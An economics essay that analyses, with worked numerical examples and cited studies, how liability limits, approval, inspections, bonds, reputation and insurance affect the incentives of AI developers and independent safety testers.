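In the running example, suppose releasing a model with the flaw would do $10 billion of harm. The developer has $1 billion in assets, and repairing the flaw would cost $100 million. Assume for now that a court always makes the developer pay for as much of the harm as its assets cover.

A tester that works makes a finding with probability 0.16. Each finding saves society $9.9 billion after the cost of the repair, but saves the developer only $900 million:

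value to society = 0.16 × $9.9 billion = $1.584 billion

value to the developer = 0.16 × $900 million = $144 million

The developer gets only about a tenth of the test's benefit, but it would still buy the test, which costs about $114,000 if the developer pays for findings. It would also want the tester to work carefully, because careful testing is worth $126 million more to it than a desk check. A shortage of assets therefore can't explain why a developer in this position would skip a cheap test. The shortage matters more for decisions that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

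Delay is one such cost. Suppose another month of testing would raise the chance of catching an existing flaw from 80 to 95 per cent, but each day of delay costs $3 million. The extra month would cost $90 million and be worth $297 million to society but only $27 million to the developer. The developer would accept at most nine days of delay for that improvement, while society would benefit from a delay of up to 99 days.

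Under strict liability, the developer would need assets of at least $3.1 billion to find the extra month of testing worthwhile. If a court would instead find it negligent for skipping that month and hold it liable for every flaw it missed, the threshold would fall to about $2.3 billion, because the longer test would also free the developer from liability for any flaw that remained. With $1 billion, the developer would choose the shorter test under either rule.

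The developer must also be willing to act on what the tester finds.

| Developer's assets | Value of careful testing to the developer | Would it repair a known flaw? |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion or more | $1.584 billion | Yes |
| $1 billion | $144 million | Yes |
| $200 million | $16 million | Yes |
| $80 million | $0 | No |

In the last row, the developer can't afford the repair. Even if someone lent it the money, it would spend $100 million to protect $80 million. The test is then useful only if somebody else can stop the release. If a regulator would block the model once the flaw was reported, this developer has a reason to bribe the tester to hide it.

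A richer developer may also ignore a finding if victims are unlikely to trace the harm to it. With $1 billion in assets and a one in ten chance of having to pay, it expects to lose $100 million by releasing a flawed model, the same amount as the repair costs. If the chance were any lower, it would save money by leaving the flaw in place. A court could normally make up for undetected cases by multiplying the damages, but it can't collect more than the developer owns.

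Inconclusive results create a similar problem. Suppose a tester can't prove that a model is dangerous but reports a 5 per cent chance that it is, and the developer could remove the danger by restricting the model at a cost of $100 million. The restriction would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million in expected damages. The developer may still restrict the model out of conscience or concern for its reputation, but the threat of damages wouldn't be enough to make it do so.

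### Liability, testing and approval

Regulators could require testing or control release instead of relying on the developer's fear of having to pay damages. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, compare these policies in a model with one developer and two periods. In the first period, the developer can release its AI to everyone or beta test it on a limited number of users. In the second, it can release the AI to everyone or withdraw it.

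Each user gains *u* from the AI, after subtracting any harm to that user, and causes expected harm *h* to each of the *N* people in the population. The developer charges users the full *u*. Society gains from a release if:

*u* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*h*

The developer ignores the harm to everyone else and releases the AI if *u* ≥ *χh*, where *χ* is 1 if the developer suffers from the harm like anyone else and 0 if it doesn't. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that developers are at least as optimistic as society about the risks, so the developer may underestimate *h*.

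When the risk is high enough to make beta testing worthwhile, the developer tests on too many people. Beta testing exposes the public to harm, and the developer ignores most of that harm. The best number of test users is:

*μ* = *κ* × (*α*Λ*N* / *κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*))

A test with *κ* users is certain to produce information, so it needn't be larger. The lower *α* is, the more informative small tests are. Λ is the expected future benefit of the information divided by the immediate net cost of adding one test user. If *α* is 0.5, a developer whose Λ is twice society's will choose a test four times as large as it should, or one with *κ* users if that is smaller.

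Full liability solves these problems if the developer and society agree about the risks, because the developer then expects to pay for all the harm its decisions cause. An optimistic developer underestimates how much it is likely to pay. In the running example, a developer that thinks the chance of a flaw is 2 per cent instead of 20 would value careful testing at about $158 million instead of $1.584 billion, even with unlimited assets. Optimism can therefore weaken the effect of liability about as much as a shortage of assets.

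Limited liability can lead a developer to release an AI that society would be better off without, even when everyone agrees about the risks. In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer's payments can't exceed its revenue in each period. Suppose each user pays $100 and the AI is harmless with probability 0.9. Otherwise, each user causes $2,000 of harm to other people. The expected harm is $200 per user, so society would be better off without the AI. Under full liability, the developer expects to pay $200 per user and doesn't release the AI. If liability is capped at revenue, the developer expects to pay only $10 per user and keep $90, so it releases the AI.

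A charge set in advance would do better. The regulator would demand the expected $200 before release and collect all $100 of revenue, leaving the developer with no profit. But the same charge wouldn't prevent excessive beta testing, because the developer would still ignore any harm beyond its revenue.

### How the results changed between versions

The paper's conclusions about approval and capped liability changed when its model changed. In the first version (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), the developer also chose how novel its AI would be, and more novelty brought more uncertainty. Approval alone was not enough, because the developer could choose a design that was too risky but still good enough to approve.

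Suppose one design brings in $100 million in revenue and does $10 million of harm to others, while another brings in $110 million and does $40 million of harm. The first is better for society, but both do more good than harm. A regulator that approves any design with a net benefit would allow either, so the developer would build the second.

In that first version, mandatory testing combined with capped liability worked whenever testing was worthwhile. The test revealed the harm for certain, so the cap no longer mattered. In the example with $100 of revenue per user, a developer that knew its AI was harmful would lose all its revenue by releasing it, while one that knew its AI was harmless would pay nothing. The policy's only drawback was that it delayed models that were safe enough to release immediately. Guerreiro and colleagues argued that this drawback was small, because testing takes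 up little of an AI's useful life.

In the September 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues assumed that tests leave some uncertainty. Suppose each user still has an 8 per cent chance of causing $2,000 of harm after the test. The expected harm is $160 per user, but a developer with capped liability expects to pay only $8, so it releases the AI. Mandatory testing no longer makes up for the cap on liability.

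That revision also covered a regulator that threatens to reject any design except the best one for society. The threat isn't credible, because once the developer has built a second-best design that does more good than harm, the regulator would rather approve it.

By March 2025, Guerreiro and colleagues had removed the choice of design from their model. In the revised model, mandatory testing and approval achieve the best outcome for society, even under limited liability. The May 2026 version has the same result.

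| Version | What the developer chooses | What a test reveals | Does capped liability lead to the right release decision after a test? | Do testing and approval achieve the best outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Design, testing and release | All the harm | Yes | No, the design is too risky |
| September 2024 | Design, testing and release | Some of the harm | No | No, the design may be too risky |
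| March 2025 and May 2026 | Testing and release | Some of the harm | No | Yes |

The later result doesn't refute the earlier objection to approval, because the later model assumes that the AI already exists. Regulators should still worry that a developer will start a needlessly dangerous project and present them with a finished AI that is just good enough to approve.

Approval has a clear advantage over damages when developers can't pay for the harm, because a regulator can refuse a release whatever the developer owns. The regulator also doesn't need to know how optimistic the developer is, because it can cap the number of test users at a level every developer will want to reach. A single tax per user would affect optimistic and pessimistic developers differently. If the tax depended on what developers claimed to believe, they would exaggerate their pessimism to pay less.

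### What approval still needs from a tester

In the model, beta testing produces information that everyone can see, and there is no outside tester who might shirk. With an outside tester, the regulator can't tell whether a pass came from careful testing or a desk check. In the running example, the expected harm from releasing the AI model is about $476 million after a careful pass and about $1.84 billion after a desk check. If the AI model would bring society $1 billion in other benefits, the regulator should approve it in the first case and refuse it in the second. The regulator therefore still needs a contract that makes the tester do careful work.

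Beta testing with ordinary users is also a poor way to find rare dangers. If one user in a million would use a model to make a weapon, a beta test with 10,000 users has only about a 1 per cent chance of including such a person. An outside tester can search for the danger deliberately by attacking the model, without exposing the public to it. Guerreiro and colleagues mention expert attacks of this kind but leave them out of their analysis for simplicity.

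Their two-stage policy also assumes that the developer can withdraw the AI. If it can't, the best policy in the model is to approve or forbid the release on the evidence available at the start. This case is relevant to developers that let anyone download their AI models, because they can't take back the copies.

In April 2026, Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to its Claude Mythos model under a programme called Project Glasswing. Guerreiro and colleagues cite this as the kind of beta testing their model predicts. It is also consistent with the running example, in which even a developer with too few assets to pay for the harm does some testing. A voluntary programme may still be smaller or larger than society would want.

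### Too few inspectors

A regulator may not have enough experts to check every developer. In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) ask how a principal should divide a limited number of inspections among several companies. Each company decides whether to follow costly safety procedures, and skipping them may lead to a disaster. The principal can withhold payment after a disaster or a failed inspection, but it can't impose a fine.

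Let *w* be the company's expected pay, *a* the chance of a disaster if it skips the procedures, *b* the chance of an inspection and *k* the cost of the procedures. The company will follow them if:

*w* × [1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] ≥ *k*

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a company that skips the procedures loses its pay.

Suppose the procedures cost $10 million, the project is worth $100 million, and skipping the procedures creates a 1 per cent chance of disaster. Without inspections, even a company that received the whole $100 million would save $10 million by skipping them and lose only $1 million on average. Fallah and Jordan prove that if disasters are rare enough (in this example, a chance below 10 per cent), no contract that pays a share of the project's value can make a company safe without inspections.

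If the chance of inspection is 20 per cent, the company needs to expect about $48 million in pay. If it is 40 per cent, about $25 million is enough. Two inspectors could therefore keep ten companies following the safety procedures by visiting two at random, provided each company stood to lose $48 million. If the companies knew in advance which two the inspectors would visit, the other eight could skip the procedures without being caught.

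AI regulators don't usually pay developers, but they could threaten to withdraw permission to sell a model. The profit from selling it would then take the place of *w*. A developer with little profit to lose would need more frequent inspections.

Fallah and Jordan find that when inspections become more expensive, the principal should inspect less often and pay companies more. When safety procedures become more expensive, the principal should also pay more, but may not need to inspect more often, because the higher pay can be enough to make companies comply.

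If companies differ only in how expensive they are to inspect, the regulator may spend its whole inspection budget on the cheaper ones. An AI developer could therefore discourage inspections by making them more expensive, for example by scattering its records or delaying access. The regulator could respond by charging the developer for the extra inspection time, if the developer can afford it.

Inspections in this model always reveal whether the company followed the safety procedures. But an AI inspector can shirk like any other tester, so a regulator might have to spend part of its budget checking the inspectors.

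### Evidence from polluting subsidiaries

Limited liability also protects a parent company that owns a riskier subsidiary. If the subsidiary can't pay for the harm it does, the parent may keep the rest of the group's money out of the victims' reach. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studied how this protection affects industrial pollution in the United States.

Akey and Appel studied the effects of the Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *United States v. Bestfoods*, which made it harder in some parts of the country to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. They compared subsidiaries whose parents gained protection with subsidiaries whose parents' liability hadn't changed. Stronger protection led to a 5 to 9 per cent increase in toxic emissions. The evidence suggests that emissions rose because the subsidiaries invested less in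 pollution control rather than because they produced more goods.

Lennox and Li found no such decline in care among UK audit firms, but there the new protection covered only the partners' personal assets. For polluting subsidiaries, it covered the parent companies' money, which would otherwise have paid for the clean-up.

The pollution evidence supports the prediction that owners take less care when they have less to lose, but it is a weaker guide to the size of the effect in AI. Factories release measurable amounts of pollution every year, and other environmental laws still applied to them after the decision. An AI developer may never have caused a major disaster and may face few specific safety rules. Still, a rich technology company that puts its most dangerous model in a thinly funded subsidiary would have a similar incentive to spend less on testing.

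### Making lenders and partners liable

*Extended liability* makes another company pay for harm that the company at fault can't cover. The other company could be a parent, a lender, an investor or a business partner. Making a tester liable for a developer's model is also extended liability, but most testers are too small to add much to what the developer can pay.

Extended liability can make testing better if the richer company can see what the developer is doing. A lender that has to pay for a disaster could refuse to fund a release until the developer had tested the model thoroughly. If the lender can't observe the developer's care, however, liability can make matters worse. Pitchford (1995) demonstrated this in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?*

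Suppose a developer with no assets borrows $500 million for a project that will earn $2 billion unless a disaster wipes out the revenue. Careful testing costs the developer $180 million, mostly through delay, and lowers the chance of a disaster from 18 to 4 per cent. The lender can't tell whether the developer has tested carefully, and competition forces the lender to charge just enough to break even.

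| | Lender not liable | Lender liable for $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment needed if the developer tests carefully | $521 million | $729 million |
| Developer's gain from careful testing, before its cost | $207 million | $178 million |
| Does the developer test carefully? | Yes | No |
| Repayment the lender actually charges | $521 million | $1.71 billion |
| Chance of a disaster | 4% | 18% |

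The lender passes its expected damages on to the developer through a higher repayment. This leaves the developer with less profit to lose in a disaster, so careful testing is no longer worth $180 million to it. The lender foresees this and raises the repayment again. Victims would receive up to $5 billion from the lender, but a disaster would be more than four times as likely. Pitchford concluded that making lenders fully liable can increase accidents and that partial liability can work better.

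If the lender could observe the testing, it and the developer would be willing to pay for longer and more expensive tests. Careful testing would save them a combined $980 million, compared with $280 million if the lender weren't liable.

The effect of extended liability also depends on who sets the contract's terms. *The Benefits of Extended Liability* (Hiriart and Martimort, 2006) models a principal that designs the contract but can't observe how carefully the agent works. If the principal already takes most of the profit, making it liable can give it a reason to offer the agent a larger reward for avoiding accidents. A competitive lender has no such profit to give up. Extended liability is therefore more promising when applied to a powerful partner that dictates a developer's contract than to a bank that competes to lend to the developer.

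A rule that makes partners liable only if they get involved in safety can discourage useful supervision. Under *Bestfoods*, a parent company can be directly liable if it runs the polluting operations itself, but not just because it owns the subsidiary. If the same rule applied to AI, an investor might avoid asking about test results to protect itself from lawsuits. Basing liability on ownership or funding would remove that reason to stay ignorant, but it could make risky projects harder to finance.

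### Protection in exchange for testing

Safe harbours could protect tested developers as well as testers. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed legal protection for developers certified by approved private bodies.

Supporters of legal protection can argue that the risk of lawsuits currently discourages developers from testing. If a tester warns a developer about a danger and the developer releases the model anyway, the report may become evidence against the developer in court, so the developer might prefer not to commission the test. Legal protection could overcome that reluctance without a law that makes testing compulsory. If the developer could pay for only a small part of the harm anyway, this protection might reduce deterrence only a little while making testing much better.

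But a developer with few assets also gains little from protection. In the running example, the developer with $1 billion expects to pay $40 million for flaws that survive a careful test. It already has good reason to buy that test. If the law offered protection only after the extra month of testing, the month would be worth $37 million to the developer instead of $27 million. That is still far below the month's $90 million cost, so the developer would turn down the offer.

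If passing any test brings the developer protection, careful testing no longer reduces the damages it pays. When repairs are expensive, the average repair bill would be $16 million after careful testing and $2 million after a desk check, so the developer could save $14 million by hiring a tester that misses most flaws. Society would lose the careful test's expected benefits of about $1.39 billion.

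A better safe harbour would require a specified depth of testing, full access for the tester and repair of every serious flaw found. It would not cover harm from dangers that the developer knew about and concealed. The case for it is stronger if a regulator also has to approve the release. In the 2025 and 2026 versions of the model by Guerreiro and colleagues, testing and approval achieve the best outcome without any liability, but those versions assume that everyone sees the same test results. A real developer could hide a dangerous result from the regulator, and the threat of losing its $1 billion gives it one reason to disclose the result instead.

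Protection would also take compensation away from victims. After a $10 billion disaster, the developer's assets would cover only a tenth of their losses, but under a complete safe harbour victims would receive nothing from the developer.

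## Can bonds, insurance or reputation replace penalties that cannot be collected?

A missed danger may be discovered years after a test, and by then the tester may have little money for a court to take. A *bond* avoids this problem because the tester deposits money before it starts work. It gets the money back if no missed danger is discovered within an agreed period, and otherwise loses it.

### Bonds and withheld pay

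In the running example, a tester that forfeits money after a miss needs about $714,000 at stake before careful work is worthwhile. The stake can be a fee that the commissioning party is still holding, or money that the tester has deposited. A deposit has the same effect as assets that a court can take, so each dollar of it cuts the rent by a dollar:

rent = $586,000 − bond

A bond of $586,000 removes the rent entirely if every miss surfaces. If fewer do, the bond has to be much larger.

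| Share of misses that surface | Total stake needed | Bond that removes the rent | Fee with that bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $714,000 | $586,000 | $129,000 |
| Half | $1.43 million | $1.3 million | $129,000 |
| One in ten | $7.14 million | $7.01 million | $129,000 |

As under strict liability, the fee covers the work and what a careful tester expects to lose through honest misses. A tester with $300,000 could post about half of the bond in the first row, but only about 4 per cent of the bond in the last row.

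Withholding the fee works even for a tester with no savings, but the tester has to pay its staff while it waits. If it needs $100,000 in advance, the commissioning party still has to withhold the full $714,000, because the tester can't forfeit money it has already spent on salaries. The expected cost of careful work therefore rises from $686,000 to $786,000. Borrowing the $100,000 doesn't help if the lender takes its repayment out of the withheld fee, because the tester then has less to lose.

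Bonds also tie up money that the tester could have spent on staff or computing time. Suppose each dollar of bond costs the tester 40 cents in lost opportunities over the years it is locked away. The cheapest contract then uses a bond of about $418,000, and careful work costs the commissioning party about $267,000 on average. With a larger bond, the commissioning party would have to pay a higher fee to compensate the tester for tying up more money.

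One bond can cover several jobs. Suppose a tester examines ten unrelated models at the same time and loses its bond and all ten fees if even one miss surfaces. A bond of about $261,000 is then enough to remove the rent from all ten jobs, provided every miss surfaces. The tester with $300,000 could afford that. But even if it worked carefully on every model, it would lose the bond and all ten fees about a third of the time, and a small organisation might not survive the loss.

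The parties also have to agree on who holds the bond. A developer that kept forfeited bonds could profit by alleging misses, so a tester would have good reason not to deposit money with it. A developer might also quietly return a bond after a miss that hurt only outsiders. A regulator or an independent trustee has less reason to do either.

### What bonds did to Texas oil producers

A bonding rule shuts out testers that can't raise the money for a bond. Texas required bonds from oil and gas producers, which are supposed to plug their wells when production ends. If a producer goes bankrupt first, it leaves the state with *orphan wells* that can pollute groundwater. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened when the state made every producer post a bond.

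In 2001, Texas passed a law that required producers to deposit their own assets or buy a *surety bond*, under which an insurer promises to pay the state for environmental costs that a bankrupt producer leaves behind. The law applied to each firm from its next annual licence renewal, between March 2002 and February 2003. Boomhower (2015) explains in *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* that renewal dates depended on when a firm had first applied for a licence, so in any month of that year he could compare firms that already had bonds with otherwise similar firms that didn't need them yet.

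The rule raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by 5 to 7 percentage points, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Small firms accounted for most of the increase. Among the smallest fifth of producers, 28 per cent left, up from 16.5 per cent the year before, while the rate for the largest fifth stayed at about 7 per cent. The smallest four fifths of firms also cut their output by about 5 per cent once they had bonds.

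Environmental outcomes improved at the same time. Departing firms left 65 per cent fewer orphan wells per lease, violations of water protection rules fell by about a quarter, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from wells) fell by 69 per cent. These figures compare Texas before and after the change, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison of firms with different renewal dates. Using neighbouring Louisiana as a control, Boomhower found a 51 per cent fall in blowouts.

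Some of this improvement came about because most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) adds that the small drillers with the worst records left the market and violations by large drillers barely changed.

The bonds had these effects even though they were small. A Texas company with 100 wells has to post $250,000, or $2,500 per well, but plugging an abandoned well typically costs $20,000 to $40,000, according to the Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies’ Parting Gift*. Small bonds probably had these effects because sureties charge more to firms with weak finances or bad safety records, which can drive those firms out even when the bonds would cover little of what they might owe.

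Firms can also avoid the cost of plugging by selling their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that wells with low revenue often pass to firms with lower revenue. Wells produce similar amounts after a sale, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could do something similar by selling an old model to a company with few assets, unless the bond stayed with the model.

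The Texas results support bonding where the public can see the damage and tell who caused it. An orphan well is easy to find and has a last registered owner, while a dangerous ability that a tester overlooked may never be discovered. Small size is a poor guide to quality in AI testing. Some of the best-known testers are small nonprofits, so a rule that removed more than a quarter of the smallest organisations could remove scarce expertise. A donor could post a nonprofit's bond, but the tester would then be risking the donor's money and would have less reason to be careful.

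### Future business as a stake

A tester with no savings may still have future income to lose. Suppose it does one test a year for a flat fee, and every client abandons it once a miss becomes known. It will work carefully if:

0.14 × *d* × (value of future business) ≥ $100,000

Here *d* is the share of misses that clients learn about, assuming they do so before the next test. The value of future business depends on the tester's profit per test and how long it expects to stay in business. If the tester discounts future income at 5 per cent a year, it must earn the following profit on each test.

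| Share of misses that clients learn about | Tester is sure to survive | 20% chance of closing each year |
|---|---|---|
| All | $64,000 | $252,000 |
| Half | $100,000 | $475,000 |
| One in ten | $386,000 | $2.26 million |

Reputation can therefore be a cheap substitute for fines. The $64,000 is far less than the $586,000 rent under a forfeitable fee, because the same future profits are at stake in every test. But the table also shows that this advantage disappears quickly when misses stay hidden or the tester may not be around for long. A nonprofit that depends on one grant, or a team whose members expect to take jobs elsewhere next year, has little future business to protect.

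The prospect of losing future business can also deter a tester only if that business is profitable. In Kashyap and Kovrijnykh's model, future business can stand in for conditional fees, but competing rating agencies cut their prices to win clients. If competition drove the fee in the running example down to $100,000, the tester would make no profit, so it would lose nothing if its clients left.

Reputation also works only if clients want accurate tests. A developer looking for an easy pass won't leave a tester for being lenient. If half of all clients would stay after learning of a miss, the tester's incentives weaken about as much as if half of all misses stayed hidden. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, expects developers' preference for lenient auditors to outweigh auditors' fear of a damaged reputation.

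Even clients that care about accuracy may not carry out a threat to leave after a missed flaw. A careful tester still misses a flaw in 4 per cent of tests, so clients that always left after a miss would drop it after 25 tests on average. Only a handful of organisations can test the most advanced models, so a developer might have nobody better to hire and would be tempted to accept the tester's excuse. A tester that expected this would worry less about losing the client.

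Testers that take no fees, such as METR, risk losing donations, access to models and their staff's reputations. The threat of losing access is a flawed incentive, because a tester may lose access for reporting too many dangers as well as for missing one.

### Insurance that depends on seeing the work

An insurer can pay for harm that a tester couldn't afford to cover, but the insured tester may then stop worrying about missing safety problems. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with a rule that bars people from a risky activity unless they own a minimum amount of assets.

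An asset requirement keeps out the people with the least to lose, who would take the least care, but it also keeps out some whose activity would do more good than harm. Shavell shows that the best requirement is always lower than the possible harm. People who could pay for almost all of the harm already have almost the right incentives, so society gains little by excluding them and loses the benefits of what they do. This result assumes that care makes accidents less likely. If care instead makes accidents less severe, Kim and Koh (2019) find in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* that a complete ban on people who couldn't pay can be best.

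Requiring insurance rather than a minimum level of assets can let poorer people take part in a risky activity. In one of Shavell's examples, with his units read as thousands of dollars, an activity has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. Some people gain $5,000 from it and others gain $15,000, so only the second group should take part. An asset requirement of $50,000 deters the first group, because they would expect to lose $5,000, but it also excludes anyone in the second group who owns less than $50,000. If the law instead requires full insurance, the $10,000 premium deters the first group whatever they own, and anyone in the second group with $10,000 can take part.

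Insurance works less well when care matters and the insurer can't see it. In another of Shavell's examples, care costs $2,490 and lowers the chance of the same $100,000 harm from 15 to 10 per cent. Someone with $50,000 to lose would take care, because it saves $2,500 in expected losses. Now suppose the law requires $86,660 in assets and insurance combined. The insurance covers only losses the person could never have paid, but the premium leaves them with about $46,300 to lose. Care then saves them only about $2,320, so they no longer take it and the chance of harm rises to 15 per cent.

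The difference is larger for a tester with no assets. Suppose a miss in the running example causes $10 million of harm, and the law requires the tester to insure against all of it.

| | Insurer sees the tester's work | Insurer doesn't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Premium for careful work | $400,000 | $1.8 million |
| Premium for a desk check | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| What the tester does | Works carefully | Desk check |
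| Lowest fee the tester could accept | $500,000 | $1.8 million |

If the insurer can't see the work, the tester saves $100,000 by doing only a desk check, whatever the premium. The insurer expects this and sets the premium accordingly. It could restore the incentive to test properly by making the tester pay the first $714,000 of any claim, but the tester doesn't have that money.

Insurance still helps if the insurer recognises desk checks only half the time. If it refuses to cover those it recognises, a tester with $200,000 left after paying its premium will work carefully. The tester's rent is then $100,000 instead of $586,000. A commissioning party could do the same inspection without an insurer, but an insurer that covers $10 million has a strong reason to pay for it, because careful work saves $1.4 million in expected claims.

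### When an insurer would pay to look

In the preprint *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) doubts that more insurance money will help clients recognise good professionals unless insurers also inspect them. He studies firms that use AI to produce their work. An AI can write a fluent report for anyone, so a fluent report is weak evidence that a firm's staff could have caught the AI's mistakes. The same problem applies to testers that hand their analysis to AI agents.

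In Bauer's model, a firm promises to compensate the client if the AI makes a mistake that the firm fails to catch. The promise costs less for a firm with skilled staff, so a large enough promise can distinguish skilled firms from unskilled ones. An insurer covers part of the promise, and learns how skilled the firm is with probability *q*. If the firm has capital *W*, the insurer has capacity *K*, and premiums just cover expected claims, the amount of money that helps clients tell the two kinds of firm apart is at most:

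*W* + *qK*

If a tester has $300,000 and its insurer has $10 million, together they would provide $10.3 million of such money when the insurer's inspection always reveals the tester's skill, $1.3 million when it does so a tenth of the time, and only the tester's $300,000 when the insurer never inspects.

Bauer's premium formula implies that an insurer acting alone has no reason to pay for this inspection. Suppose only skilled firms make the promise. Their insurance claims are the same whether or not the insurer inspects them. Without an inspection, the insurer can charge them the average rate for the profession, which is higher than their risk justifies. Inspecting them would cost the insurer money and reduce their premiums. It would also help clients recognise skilled firms, but Bauer notes that the insurer doesn't capture this value.

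The conclusion depends on the insurer having no rival that could inspect firms and offer the skilled ones a lower price, and on skill being fixed before the insurer sets the premium. In the running example, inspection reduces claims by making the tester work harder, so the insurer has a reason to pay for it. An insurer is therefore more likely to check that a tester works hard than to help clients find out which testers are skilled.

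### Letting insurers hire the testers

The proposals discussed so far would insure the tester. Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes insuring the developer instead and letting the insurer choose who tests it. He was responding to plans such as the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, which would require the largest developers to hire licensed private auditors. Weil objects that developers would pick lenient auditors. Under his proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of liability cover and check that insurers can pay, and insurers would either assess the developers themselves or hire independent testers to do it.

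Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which certifies the safety of electrical and other products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid when faulty wiring burned down buildings. Manufacturers now pay for UL's tests, but Weil argues that this doesn't justify letting AI developers pay for theirs. People who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, so they demand honest tests, whereas AI can hurt people who never bought it. Shavell similarly finds that compulsory insurance tends to be undesirable when a firm's only potential victims are its own customers. Weil's closer model is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund to rate the safety of cars.

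Having an insurer pay for some of the harm would matter most for expensive precautions. The developer in the earlier example has $1 billion in assets and a model that could do $10 billion of harm. An extra month of testing would cost it $90 million and save it only $27 million. If an insurer covered another $2.1 billion of harm and required the extra month as a condition of cover, the month would save the developer and insurer $90 million between them, just enough to justify its cost. An insurer could easily enforce this condition because it can see whether a developer delayed a release.

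The insurer would find it harder to see whether the tester used the month well. The tester still has few assets, so the insurer must offer it the same rent as any other commissioning party. An insurer with $2.1 billion at risk should be willing to pay that rent, because careful testing would save it about $294 million in expected claims compared with a desk check. The insurer also has no motive to bribe the tester to hide a flaw. But an insurer that learned of a danger could cancel the policy and tell nobody, which is one reason to support Weil's proposal that insurers disclose their risk assessments and face liability for false ones.

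### Competing insurers or a single one

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives a general test for proposals like this, which is that insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that cover encourages. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, thinks insurers can help most with catastrophes that hurt outsiders, where ordinary market pressure is weak. But he also cites critics who found insurers underpricing risks to gain market share and encouraging clients to tick boxes or hide information.

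Weil and Trout disagree about where to use insurance. Weil relies on competition between insurers to price risks accurately, and would limit compulsory cover to harms that private capital can pay for. An insurer facing a catastrophe larger than its capital is as judgment-proof as the developer, and he admits that such an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For larger disasters, he suggests making every leading developer pay a share of the damage when one of them causes a catastrophe, as US law does for nuclear reactor operators. He would also consider punitive damages for near misses and government backstops.

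Trout would instead focus compulsory cover on catastrophes. He prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a *mutual*, which is owned by its policyholders. He would also bar developers from relying on a pure captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures, since that would leave the risk within the same group.

Competition does little to make insurers price rare disasters accurately. If a disaster has a 1 per cent chance each year, an insurer that ignores it has about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without a claim. In the meantime, it can undercut rivals that pay for thorough testing. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it. However, a mutual owned by a few developers might settle for whatever level of testing suited all of them, so it would need outside supervision too.

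### What insurers sell in 2026

Insurers already sell some cover for AI. Weil reports that Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and that underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against losses from chatbot errors. Some cyber insurers also cover AI-caused security failures and deepfake fraud.

However, most exposure is in older policies that neither expressly include nor exclude AI risks, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). Insurers call this "silent coverage", and Trout and colleagues warn that insurers haven't priced it. Nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters in one survey thought their clients managed AI risks adequately, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had mature controls on autonomous AI agents. Staff from the insurers QBE and Generali helped write the report, but its lead author's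 employer sells AI cover and would benefit from a larger market.

Bauer writes that some insurers began to exclude generative AI from general liability policies in January 2026. Over the same period, other insurers began to offer explicit AI liability cover, with limits in the tens of millions of dollars per organisation. A $50 million policy would do little to change the decision about the extra month of testing. It would raise the amount the month saves the developer from $27 million to $28.5 million, while the month costs $90 million.

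Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 to businesses that use AI agents, if insurers share incident data and agree on standards. They recommend that insurers require regular tests and use the results to set premiums, which would give testers a new group of clients. But they advise insurers to exclude, at least for now, losses from failures at the companies that supply the underlying models. Three suppliers account for over 80 per cent of use, so one defect could produce claims from thousands of policyholders at once.

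A testing firm would normally look to professional liability insurance to back its promise to pay for missed dangers. Trout and colleagues find that this is one of several kinds of policy with silent cover, meaning that the policy neither explicitly includes nor excludes AI risks. Such cover is fragile because the insurer could add a broad exclusion for generative AI at the next renewal, which could leave the firm's main line of work uninsured.
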